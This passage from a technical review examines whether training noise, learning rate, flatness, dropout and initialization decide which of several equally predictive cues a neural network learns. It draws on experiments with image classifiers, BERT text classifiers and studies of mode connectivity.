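The result was clearer for 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. All but one were trained further on ImageNet, with different settings. The flatter versions consistently made more errors on drawings, sketches and other unusual images, and they tended to have been trained with higher learning rates. Larger steps change the pretrained features more, and those features were already robust because CLIP had learned them from a much larger dataset. A large learning rate can therefore favor more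 reliable features when a network starts from random weights, but damage those features when the network already has them.

To check whether these results were specific to large models, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same kinds of data augmentation, flatter ones usually did better. Across all the ResNets, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, the correlation was −0.68 for one version, so sharper models tended to have lower error.

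Sharpness varied with the learning rate in these experiments, even where the learning rate did not predict accuracy. This could explain why flatness sometimes seems to improve generalization, since a learning rate that happens to suit the task may produce both flatness and good generalization. Kwag and colleagues suggest that the evidence also conflicts because the effect of limiting sharpness depends on which examples dominate the steepest direction.

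The best measure of flatness also depends on the target. In diagonal linear networks with suitably scaled weights, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. Low average sharpness therefore suits a sparse target, and low worst-case sharpness suits a target that uses many features about equally, so choosing the right measure requires knowing something about the target in advance.

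Methods that reduce sharpness directly give similarly mixed results. ASAM nearly matched a large learning rate on two of the datasets in the table but did much worse on MNIST-CIFAR. Ordinary sharpness-aware minimization, as described earlier, shifted Moon and colleagues' networks toward faint and background pixels. Neither result suggests that searching for flat solutions reliably leads networks to use the intended cue.

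### When the cues agree on every example

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images of simple objects whose color, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images in which these cues disagreed. Fully connected networks, ResNets and vision transformers all relied mainly on color, though the ResNets also used the other cues to some extent. The ranking of the cues hardly changed across ten runs from different initial weights.

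The preferred cue was also the simplest. Scimeca and colleagues measured simplicity by finding the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue by itself. Color needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They suggest that networks rely on simple cues because more weight settings implement them. This agrees with *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), which reports that randomly chosen weights produce some functions far more often than others, and that these tend to be simple.

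Solutions that used color also looked flatter, with the loss rising more slowly around them than around solutions that used orientation. When the researchers disturbed the weights of networks that used shape, size or orientation and retrained them on the tied data, the networks increasingly switched to color as the disturbance grew. Networks that already used color kept using it even after large disturbances.

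The evidence for flatness comes from plots of the loss along two random directions, not from a numerical measure of sharpness. The researchers also did not vary the learning rate or the noise. The results therefore show that the preference is predictable and associated with flatness, but not that noise or large learning rates caused it.

Networks can consistently prefer a cue that the developer doesn't want. When age, gender and ethnicity predicted the label equally well in photographs of faces, networks generally relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. A network meant to recognize age would therefore rely on the wrong cue fairly consistently, and retraining it with new seeds would be unlikely to help.

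Changing the data may work better than changing the noise. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) found that networks favored a low-level cue over a more abstract one when both were equally present. After the researchers added false patterns to the low-level cue, the networks also used the abstract cue. A developer can similarly make one cue more predictive by adding examples in which the cues disagree, but only after noticing that the training data contain two cues.

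## Does dropout make a network use both cues?

Dropout on the inputs leads a simple model to rely equally on two equally predictive cues. Dropout on hidden units, which is more common, spreads the computation over many units, but all of those units can depend on the same cue. In most experiments with several equally predictive cues, networks trained with dropout still relied on the simplest one.

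### Dropout on the inputs

Input dropout removes each input with probability p at every training step and scales up the rest to compensate. After training, the model receives all its inputs.

The random factor on each input has variance p/(1 − p) and, as shown earlier, such noise adds a penalty to the average squared error. For a linear model Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, the penalty is

p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ wⱼ² E[xⱼ²],

where E[xⱼ²] is the mean square of input j.

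For the two tied cues from before, x₁ = ±1 and x₂ = cx₁, the shares of the prediction are s₁ = w₁ and s₂ = cw₂, which add up to 1 at a perfect fit. The penalty is then proportional to

s₁² + s₂².

This is 1 if one cue supplies the whole prediction and ½ if the two contribute equally. The formula no longer contains the relative strength c, so an equal split is best even if one cue is much weaker, in which case the weaker cue gets a larger weight.

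Weight decay instead penalizes w₁² + w₂², which equals s₁² + s₂²/c², so it favors the stronger cue. Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance τ² to each input has the same effect, because it raises the average squared error by τ²(w₁² + w₂²). The table compares the shares each method favors and includes the label noise results from the earlier two-cue model.

| Method | Two identical cues | Second cue half as strong |
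|---|---|---|
| Input dropout | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Weight decay or Gaussian input noise, linear model | 50% and 50% | 80% and 20% |
| Label noise, diagonal network | initial ratio persists | 0% and 100% |

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) extends the comparison to a wider class of models, including logistic regression. To a first approximation, dropout on the features of these models acts like weight decay after the inputs are rescaled. According to *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016), dropout in deep networks has scaling invariances that weight decay lacks.

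In the linear model, input dropout makes runs with different seeds end with the same split between two identical cues, regardless of the initial weights. With squared-error loss ½(f − y)², the difference between the two cues' weights shrinks by a fraction ηp/(1 − p) per step. At η = 0.01 and p = 0.1 it halves about every 620 steps, much faster than typical drift from label noise. Input dropout can also make the two cues' weights update differently in a fully connected first layer, because one cue is sometimes present when the other is missing.

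However, the two shares now add up to only 95% of the label at p = 0.1 and 67% at p = 0.5, so the fit is no longer perfect. Dropout therefore replaces the original loss, which has many minima, with a new one that has a single minimum. An equal split also does not identify the core cue, so the model can still fail when the cues disagree.

### Cues that need several inputs

The equal split assumes that each cue is a single input. If a cue's share s comes equally from m inputs, dropout rarely removes many of them at once, and the penalty falls to s²/m. Each cue's best share is then proportional to its number of inputs. In a linear model with dropout on the pixels, if a 4-pixel watermark and a 400-pixel object were equally predictive, the watermark would supply only about 1% of the prediction.

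Dropout puts a cue at a disadvantage if it depends on a combination of inputs. Suppose all inputs are ±1, and the label equals both one input and the product of four others. The product becomes zero if dropout removes any of its four inputs. At p = 0.5, dropout multiplies the product by a random factor with a variance of 15, compared with 1 for the single input, so the best solution takes about 94% of its prediction from the single input.

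*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) reports a similar preference in neural networks. The researchers trained networks on 1,500 examples, each with 25 random inputs and an unrelated label, so any effect a network learned was spurious. Dropout weakened these effects, especially those that depended on combinations of many inputs. If the intended cue is a complicated shape and the spurious one a simple color, input dropout could therefore strengthen the preference for color.

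### When cues disagree

The dropout penalty changes when the model is a classifier with logistic loss. Helmbold and Long (2014) proved in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* that the penalty for relying on one feature never exceeds p ln 2, however large its weight, whereas the weight decay penalty grows without limit.

The bound holds because dropout removes the only feature with probability p, and the classifier then has to guess, at a loss of ln 2. If the classifier has large weights on two cues that always agree, it has to guess only when both are missing, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.1, the second cue cuts the penalty from about 0.07 to 0.007. Once both weights are large, how the total is split between them hardly affects the penalty, but gradient descent raises the smaller weight faster because the classifier is less confident when only that cue remains.

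Dropout favors sharing weight between cues that agree, but it can favor a single strong cue over many weak ones that conflict. If two features push the prediction in opposite directions on some example, dropout's penalty grows without limit as their weights increase together. Helmbold and Long constructed a task in which one feature is right 90% of the time. Each of the others is right only slightly more than half the time, but a majority vote among them is always correct. With more than 125 features and p = 0.5, dropout puts so much weight on the first feature that the classifier is wrong at least 10% of the time. On the same task, mild weight decay finds a perfect classifier.

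### Dropout on hidden units

Dropout on hidden units makes the units more equal. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied linear networks with one hidden layer of r units. Let vᵢ be the incoming weights of unit i and uᵢ its outgoing weights. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, dropout adds the penalty

p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖².

At the lowest total loss, the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ is the same for every unit. Mianjy and colleagues confirmed this in networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units. Averaged over 50 runs, the differences between units went to zero, and faster at higher dropout rates.

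A linear network can equalize its units without changing its function, so this part of the effect moves the network along a symmetry tie. But the penalty also weakens each component of the function and can eliminate the weakest. Suppose the target has two components with strengths 4 and 1. With two hidden units and p = 0.5, the network learns the first at a strength of about 2.67 and doesn't learn the second. With 100 hidden units, it learns them at about 3.95 and 0.95. Dropout in a narrow layer can therefore make a network use fewer components of the input.

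For two tied cues, dropout's penalty on a hidden unit depends only on how strongly the unit responds to the training inputs. A unit that responds to shape can give the same responses as one that responds to color, so a layer of 100 shape units has the same penalty as a layer with 50 shape units and 50 color units. If the cues are identical inputs to a fully connected first layer, dropout after that layer leaves the difference between their weights unchanged during training, as label noise does.

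Dropout also puts little pressure on a wide layer to find a second cue. If 100 units each supply 1% of the prediction, dropout at p = 0.5 changes the prediction by about 10% at a typical step. The penalty is 0.01, compared with 1 for a single input at the same dropout rate. Dropout will almost never remove all 100 units at once.

### Units that all do the same thing

In nonlinear networks, dropout can even make the hidden units more alike. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, derived the exact penalty for dropout on the last hidden layer with squared-error loss. To compute it, up to a constant factor, square each unit's contribution to the output on each training example and add up the squares. If two units together must produce given outputs, this sum is smallest when each contributes half of every output. The two units' responses are then proportional to each other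 across the training examples, and if one unit reads color, the other may read it too.

Zhang and Xu trained networks with 1,000 tanh units to fit a curve, starting from weights that ordinary training hardly changes. With dropout, the units' incoming weights gathered in a few directions, an effect called condensation. Adding dropout after a network had reached a low loss also caused condensation, while SGD with a batch size of 2 and no dropout did not produce clear condensation. Dropout also reduced the number of distinct weight directions in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) lists dropout as one of three explanations for condensation, along with early training and the structure of the loss landscape, but notes that researchers do not yet fully understand it.

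Condensation can improve generalization. When the target was a network with two hidden units and six free parameters, the 1,000-unit network trained on more than six examples generalized well with dropout and poorly without it, averaged over ten runs. But these tests did not include competing cues. A network whose units are all nearly the same is robust to losing any one of them, but it can still fail completely if the cue they share stops predicting the label.

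### The noise that dropout adds

The penalties above come from averaging the loss over all dropout patterns. Real training usually samples one pattern per example at each step, which adds noise to the updates. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that there has been little theory of SGD and dropout together.

*The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) separated the two effects by averaging each gradient over k dropout patterns, which leaves the average loss unchanged but divides the variance of the dropout noise by k. In recurrent language models trained on two small text datasets, predictions on held-out text got worse as k increased. Adding noise of the right size to training with k = 4 restored the performance of ordinary dropout. The penalty also helped by itself, since models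 trained with k = 32 overfitted less than models without dropout.

Zhang and Xu found that the penalty was enough on a simpler task. They trained a two-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits at a small learning rate. Test accuracy was above 88% with either dropout or the penalty alone, and 79% with neither. The two results are compatible because the effect of the noise should shrink with the learning rate while the penalty stays the same.

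Neither experiment tested which cues a model used. But the approximate penalty that Wei and colleagues derived for cross-entropy loss nearly disappears when a model gives one answer a probability close to 1. A network can reach that point by learning one perfectly predictive cue, which leaves little pressure to learn another. Helmbold and Long showed that this kind of approximation fails for a single input, where the exact penalty approaches p ln 2. The approximation should be more accurate when many hidden units respond to the same cue, because dropout then rarely changes the prediction much.

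### Experiments with several predictive cues

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested dropout on artificial data with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One simple feature needed only a straight boundary to separate the classes, while the 49 complex features needed boundaries with several pieces. The networks had one or two hidden layers of 100 units. Scrambling the simple feature reduced performance to chance at dropout rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.10, with almost no spread, while scrambling all the complex features left performance perfect. These rates were low, so stronger dropout might still have an effect.

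In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) tried stronger dropout on images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. All four tiles predicted which of two classes an image belonged to in training, but only one did in each test set. They trained 32 small fully connected networks per method, and the table gives the accuracy of the best one on each test set. The "upper limit" comes from training on images where only the tile that is predictive in that test set was predictive.

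| Predictive tile in the test | Upper limit | No dropout | Dropout at 0.5 | Diversity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| House number | 89.7% | 50.0% | 54.8% | 81.8% |
| Clothing | 77.4% | 51.2% | 52.9% | 69.2% |
| Photograph | 68.7% | 50.1% | 54.9% | 61.1% |

Dropout raised accuracy on all three neglected tiles, but by less than 5 percentage points. A dropout rate of 0.5 was the best of those tried. Teney and colleagues repeated the experiments five times but don't report the spread for dropout, and they describe all the standard methods as no better than chance on these tiles. The small gains could therefore be real or could come partly from picking the best of 32 networks.

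The paper's own method, the diversity penalty, worked much better. It trains the networks together and penalizes pairs whose outputs depend on the input in similar ways. But each network usually did well on only one of the four test sets, so the method spread the cues over different networks instead of training one network to use them all.

Two other experiments found no benefit from dropout. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) used two crescent-shaped classes that a network could separate almost perfectly along the horizontal axis. Dropout did not help the network also use the vertical axis, and neither did weight decay or batch normalization. The results were averages over ten runs with different data and initial weights.

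Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, added a 2 × 2-pixel square to CIFAR-10 images, whose color indicated which of two groups the object belonged to. The networks learned ten such tasks in sequence, each with new colors, and then had to classify images without squares. Dropout rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 before the last layer gave no improvement. This is a less direct test of a tie because the colors changed between tasks, and accuracy was unstable during training. But the result is what we would expect if many units in the last hidden layer detected the square.

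Changing a network's activation functions may have more effect than dropout. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on images that paired a digit with a photograph, both of which predicted the label. Networks with ReLU units tended to rely on the simpler cue, but specially learned activation functions could make a network rely on either one. Shah and colleagues had found no such effect from switching among four standard activation functions.

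These experiments all used artificial data or small images, and none tested a large language model. They mostly tested standard dropout, which removes individual values at random. The calculation for input dropout suggests that removing a whole cue at once, such as an entire tile, would put more pressure on a network to learn the others.

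## Can noise carry a network from one family of solutions to another?

Noise can carry a network over a loss barrier, but at small learning rates this takes far longer than drifting along a connected set of solutions, and usually far longer than training lasts. Large steps can make crossings quick. In experiments, networks that rely on different cues tend to stay in separate basins. Curved low-loss paths often connect such basins, but noise doesn't necessarily move a network along them.

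### How long a crossing takes

Label noise takes about 1/η² steps to move the weights a fixed distance along the manifold, where no gradient opposes the motion. At a barrier, the gradient pushes the weights back at every step, so they cross only when many random kicks happen to point uphill in close succession. Each kick moves the weights a distance proportional to η, so the number of uphill kicks needed is proportional to 1/η. The probabilities of these kicks multiply, so the waiting time for a crossing grows exponentially in 1/η.

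Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, proved matching upper and lower bounds of this form. If the gradient noise has variance v in every direction, the average number of steps needed to cross a barrier of height ΔL is roughly

exp(2ΔL/(ηv)).

The table compares this with drift for ΔL = 0.05 and v = 1, leaving out constant factors.

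| Learning rate η | Steps to cross the barrier | Steps to drift a fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.005 | 490 million | 40,000 |
| 0.0025 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 160,000 |

Halving the learning rate makes the drift four times slower but squares the crossing time. Doubling the batch size halves v, so it also squares the crossing time.

Azizian and colleagues checked the formula on a function of two variables with three valleys, using 500 runs at each learning rate η. The average time to reach the lowest valley grew with 1/η, as predicted. Some runs first fell into a deep side valley and had to climb out, so the average time depended on the hardest climb a run might face rather than on the most direct route.

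### Where the simple estimate fails

Real gradient noise is not equally strong in every direction. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, assumed that its covariance near a minimum is the Hessian divided by the batch size, which closely matched their measurements on a trained network. If the curvature along the escape route has the same size h at the minimum and at the top of the barrier, their formula for the escape time contains the factor

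exp(2BΔL/(ηh)).

For B = 128, η = 0.05 and ΔL = 0.05, this is about 130 billion when h = 10 and about 360,000 when h = 20. SGD therefore leaves sharp basins much sooner than flat ones. If crossings in both directions were common, a network would spend most of its time in the flatter of two equally good basins, regardless of which cue the solutions there used.

The strength of the noise also changes with the loss. For squared error, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, found that the escape time depends on the ratio of the loss at the top of the barrier to the loss at the minimum. It is proportional to

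(L_top/L_min)^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2),

where n is the number of steep directions at the minimum. Suppose B/(ηh) = 10 and n = 2. A barrier that rises 0.01 above a minimum with a loss of 0.01 then gives a factor of about 1,000. The same rise above a minimum with a loss of 0.001 gives about 26 billion. As the loss at the minimum goes to zero, the escape time becomes infinite. Minibatch noise with clean labels therefore can't move a network from one perfect fit to another across a barrier, though label noise still could.

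The time still grows exponentially in 1/η because η is in the exponent, although Huang and Deng describe this result as a power law in the learning rate.

Large steps can make escape much faster. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) used full-batch gradient descent to find sharp minima, then switched to SGD at the same learning rate. In every model tested, SGD reached a high-loss region within 10 steps. The minima were too sharp for SGD to stay nearby, so its distance from the minimum grew by a roughly constant factor per step, and the escape time depended only on the logarithm of the barrier height. The exponential estimate applies to basins in which SGD is stable. Even there, according to *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), theories that treat training as continuous underestimate how often SGD escapes.

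A fast escape does not always lead to a flatter solution. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) describes an artificial landscape with two flat and two sharp minima, where SGD ended at the sharp minima even when it started at a flat one.

Occasional very large jumps would also weaken the estimate, because the escape time would depend mainly on a basin's width rather than the height of its barrier. Researchers disagree about whether SGD noise produces such jumps. Xie and colleagues found that the noise was close to Gaussian for batches larger than 16, which suggests that large jumps are rare at ordinary batch sizes.

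### Text classifiers in separate basins

The best evidence that separate basins matter in practice comes from Juneja and colleagues, who studied text classifiers that all started from the same pretrained language model, BERT. The random seed changed only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the added output layer.

In one task, MNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not, despite using almost the same words. On ordinary examples, a classifier can often succeed by only checking whether the sentences share words. The researchers measured reliance on this shortcut with HANS, a test set of sentence pairs on which the shortcut fails. Classifiers with similar MNLI scores had very different HANS scores.

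They took the five best and five worst classifiers on HANS and measured the MNLI loss along the straight lines between them. They found little or no barrier between two good classifiers or two bad ones, but usually a clear barrier between a good one and a bad one.

To sort all the classifiers into basins, the researchers defined the *convexity gap*, which is the highest barrier on any part of the line between two networks. It can detect a bump that is lower than one of the endpoints. Grouping the classifiers by this gap, with no data from HANS, gave two clusters:

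- The smaller cluster mostly treated a sentence as an unordered set of words.
- The larger cluster used syntax, but with a shortcut of its own. It tended to accept any sentence that formed a complete grammatical part of the first one, so it would wrongly conclude from "If the dog barked, the cat ran" that the dog barked.

Neither basin therefore contained classifiers that had fully learned the intended task.

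A classifier's position relative to the two clusters predicted its HANS accuracy much better than its sharpness did, where sharpness is measured by how much the loss can rise near the solution. If noise had determined the strategy by favoring flat minima, we would expect sharpness to predict accuracy better. The result was similar on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, where the cluster predicted how well a classifier handled questions with reordered words. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only a few classifiers fell outside the main group.

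Further training did not generally move classifiers between basins. On the question task, some shortcut classifiers near the boundary drifted toward the better cluster. Classifiers near the center of either cluster moved closer to it, so their strategies became more fixed.

Three caveats apply. Accuracy on ordinary examples also differed somewhat between the clusters, so they were not exactly equally good. A method for reordering units found no way to align the networks better, but it might have missed one. Finally, the shortcut basin itself contained better solutions, since averaging the weights of two shortcut classifiers lowered the loss on HANS, though it did not always improve accuracy.

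Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the two strategies diverge. They joined the early layers of one MNLI classifier to the later layers of another. Accuracy hardly fell when the join was in the first three quarters of the network. When the join was later, accuracy fell markedly if the two classifiers used different strategies, but not if they used the same one. The networks therefore seem to share most of their processing and differ mainly in how the last layers use the results.

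### When fine-tuning does not change the cue

Fine-tuning on data without a spurious cue often leaves a network still relying on that cue. Lubana and colleagues took image classifiers that had learned to use the position of a small added box and fine-tuned them on images without boxes. A network that uses the box when present and the object otherwise fits these images as well as one that always ignores boxes.

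At small and medium learning rates, fine-tuned networks stayed connected to the originals by straight low-loss lines and still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier separated the fine-tuned networks from the originals, and they no longer used the box. This suggests that a large learning rate can move a network to a different family of solutions. However, the researchers warn that such a rate can also damage useful features so badly that fine-tuning resembles training from scratch.

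Networks also changed which cue they relied on, even at a small learning rate, when the box had predicted the label perfectly in the original training. Those networks had learned nothing useful about the objects, so they had to learn new features to fit images without boxes.

The researchers then designed a method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, that moves a network across a barrier. One term in its loss creates a barrier on the straight line back to the original network. Another makes the network's internal responses similar for images with and without boxes. The table shows average accuracy over three seeds for CIFAR-10 classifiers whose original training set had boxes in 80% of its images. All were fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes.

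| Method | No box | Box in a random position | Correct box, random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 69.9% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

A network that ignores the box should have about the same accuracy in the first two columns and about 10% in the third. Only the new method achieved this. All three methods scored about the same on images without boxes, so tests on those images alone would not have revealed the difference.

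The method was less successful on CIFAR-100, where networks from the 90% box setting still got 46% right from the box alone. It also requires images known to lack the spurious cue.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) also changed the training method to make networks learn more features, and this could overcome spurious correlations in simple settings. In language models, though, none of the methods tried for making a group of networks more diverse clearly improved predictions on new kinds of text, compared with a group whose members differed only at random.

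Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains between two networks after accounting for symmetries, the networks must rely on different cues. But networks can rely on different cues without a barrier between them, as the shape and color solutions do in the linear two-cue model. It is also hard in practice to account for every symmetry. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows that in some multilayer networks, solutions related by symmetry can have arbitrarily high barriers on the straight lines between them, even after some of the units are reordered.

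### Low-loss paths that noise may not follow

Many studies of image classifiers have found that apparently separate solutions are connected. According to *BUMP*, Ainsworth and colleagues showed in 2023 that reordering the hidden units of one network can remove the loss barrier between it and another. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) found the same in networks that contain several specialized subnetworks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that two networks are usually connected by a straight low-loss line only after such reordering or when they shared the early part of their training.

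Curved low-loss paths are easier to find than straight ones. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) describes a way to build low-loss paths between networks trained from different seeds without reordering their units. Huang and Deng cite a proof by Nguyen that in sufficiently large networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, all weight settings below any training loss form one connected set. In such a network, no loss barrier completely separates two families of solutions, so drift could in principle carry the weights from one to the other.

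Networks along a low-loss path can behave differently on new data. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) followed a path between two language models, one trained with AdamW and the other with a newer optimizer called Muon. The loss stayed almost level on text like the training data. On other kinds of text, models partway along the path had a lower loss than one would expect from averaging the losses of the two trained models. Ordinary training had stopped at the ends of the path rather than at these intermediate models.

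In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) offer an explanation for why training does not move the weights along such paths. They found low-loss paths between image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The loss was often lower along a path than at its ends, but the curvature, measured by both the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rose steeply toward the middle. Since noise pushes the weights toward lower curvature, it should push them back to the ends.

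To test this, they started SGD partway along a path and moved the weights back onto the path after every 15 steps. The weights returned to the nearer end, even though the loss rose slightly on the way. They returned faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as one would expect if noise caused the movement. The effect was stronger with Adam and with momentum.

Such a rise in curvature can be as hard to cross as a loss barrier. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the chance of finding the weights at a point on the path is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the steep curvatures there. If 20 steep curvatures all quadruple halfway along the path, the weights are about a million times less likely to be there than near an end. Stronger noise doesn't improve these odds, because it also strengthens the push toward the flatter ends.

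Label noise would be even less likely to carry a network across, because at small learning rates it causes almost no random motion along the manifold. If the trace rises from both ends of a path toward the middle, the drift moves the weights back to the nearer end, however long training continues. In the two-cue model, label noise could carry the weights from the stronger cue to the weaker one because the trace fell along the whole path.

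Di Carlo and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that shared the early part of their training. The loss barrier between the final networks was lower when the shared part was longer, but the rise in curvature persisted even when the barrier had nearly vanished.

These experiments followed only a few of the many possible paths, and the curvature might rise less along others. Without the repeated correction, SGD left the path, so it might find a way around the high-curvature region. The experiments also did not test whether the networks at the two ends of a path used different cues.

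## Do differences between runs come from training noise or from initialization?

Differences between runs usually come from both training noise and initialization, and it is often impossible to say how much each contributes. In standard image classifiers, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the examples produces about as much variation as changing everything, because early training amplifies almost any small difference. Some outcomes depend mainly on data order, but this can be an effect of the last few batches rather than a lasting difference in which solution the run reaches.

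### Varying one source at a time

Many experiments, including those with maze agents, use one seed for everything random in a run, so they cannot separate the sources of randomness. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, controlled each source separately and varied one at a time. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 100 runs for each row of the table.

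| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random crops and flips of the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Small numerical differences in GPU routines | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One initial weight, by the smallest amount the computer can represent | 0.21 | 10.6% |

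Changing one bit of one weight had almost the same effect as drawing all the weights again. In one pair of runs that differed only in that bit, the accuracies were 0.18 percentage points apart after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both runs finished at about 90%. In a small recurrent language model, each source of randomness and a one-bit change also produced nearly equal variation.

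The effect of varying a single source of randomness depends on the length of training. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) repeated the experiment with a 9-layer ResNet and 4,000 runs per setting. After one pass through the data, varying only the initialization, the data order or the image alterations produced 25–40% less variance than varying all three. After 64 passes, varying only the initialization gave a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points, compared with 0.160 for all three.

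This may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed. According to Jordan, Fort and colleagues found initialization mattered more than data order when the learning rate was too low, while Bouthillier and colleagues found data order mattered more.

Most of the variation in accuracy in these experiments also comes from chance differences on a particular test set. Jordan estimated that after 64 passes, the networks' true accuracy on new images of the same kind had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. The true accuracy of 1,000 ImageNet classifiers also varied little on new images of the same kind, but it varied by about 0.26 points on a test set of sketches. An experiment that traces the sources of variation in ordinary accuracy may therefore miss the variation that matters when cues disagree.

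### Why shares of variance can mislead

Let w be the initialization and d the data order. One can write a run's result as

y(w, d) = average + a(w) + b(d) + c(w, d),

where a and b are the separate effects of the two sources and c depends on the particular combination. Varying w alone produces on average the variance of a plus that of c. Varying d alone produces the variance of b plus that of c. Both experiments count c in full, so if c is large, each source seems to explain nearly everything.

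Suppose w and d can each be 0 or 1, and a network relies on color when they are equal and on shape when they differ. Changing either one while the other stays fixed switches the cue, so each source alone produces all the variation. Yet knowing only w or only d doesn't help predict which cue the network will use.

In the ResNet experiment, initialization produced about 78% as much variance as all sources together, data order 92%, image alterations 78% and GPU routines 72%. These percentages add up to 320%. If the effects had been additive, the combined standard deviation would have been 0.47 points instead of 0.26.

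A crossed design, which combines every initialization with every data order, can separate a and b from c. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) used this design to fine-tune BERT, with 25 initializations and 25 data orders on each of three small language tasks, and 15 of each on a larger one. Only the added output layer, which held 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters, started from random weights.

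| Average standard deviation of the validation score | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization fixed, data order varied | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.0028 |
| Data order fixed, initialization varied | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.0024 |
| Both varied | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.0028 |

On MRPC, fixing the initialization removed only about 10% of the variance between runs, and fixing the data order removed about 6%. Runs that differed in only one of the two therefore varied almost as much as runs that differed in both. Most of the variance came from particular combinations of initialization and data order, or from sources that neither seed controlled.

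Some seeds seemed better than others. One initialization ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth. Dodge and colleagues also found significant differences between the best and worst seeds on every task, but they picked those seeds after seeing the results. Only two of the eight comparisons would clearly remain significant after a strict correction for this selection. On the three small tasks, some runs failed to learn anything useful, so part of the variation was between successful and failed runs, not between equally good solutions.

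Pretraining results can also depend on the combination of initialization and data order. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) crossed ten initializations with ten data orders, and neither factor alone predicted how well a model would generalize after fine-tuning.

### When copies begin to share a basin

Training two copies of a partly trained network with different noise shows when noise stops affecting which basin the network reaches. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and image alterations. They measured the barrier between the two final networks in error instead of loss, and counted the copies as in the same basin if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.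 The table shows the earliest splits that met this threshold on test error.

| Network and dataset | Split after which copies shared a basin | Test error at the split | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | From the start | – | about 2% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 (3% of training) | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 (1.5%) | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Pass 18 through the data (20%) | 55% | 24% |
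| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Pass 28 (16%) | 33% | 22% |

When training was split at the start, every network except LeNet produced copies separated by a large barrier, where error rose to the level of random guessing. Differences in data order and image alterations were therefore enough to send identical initial weights to different basins. When the split came later, the same kinds of noise no longer did this, even though the networks still had much to learn.

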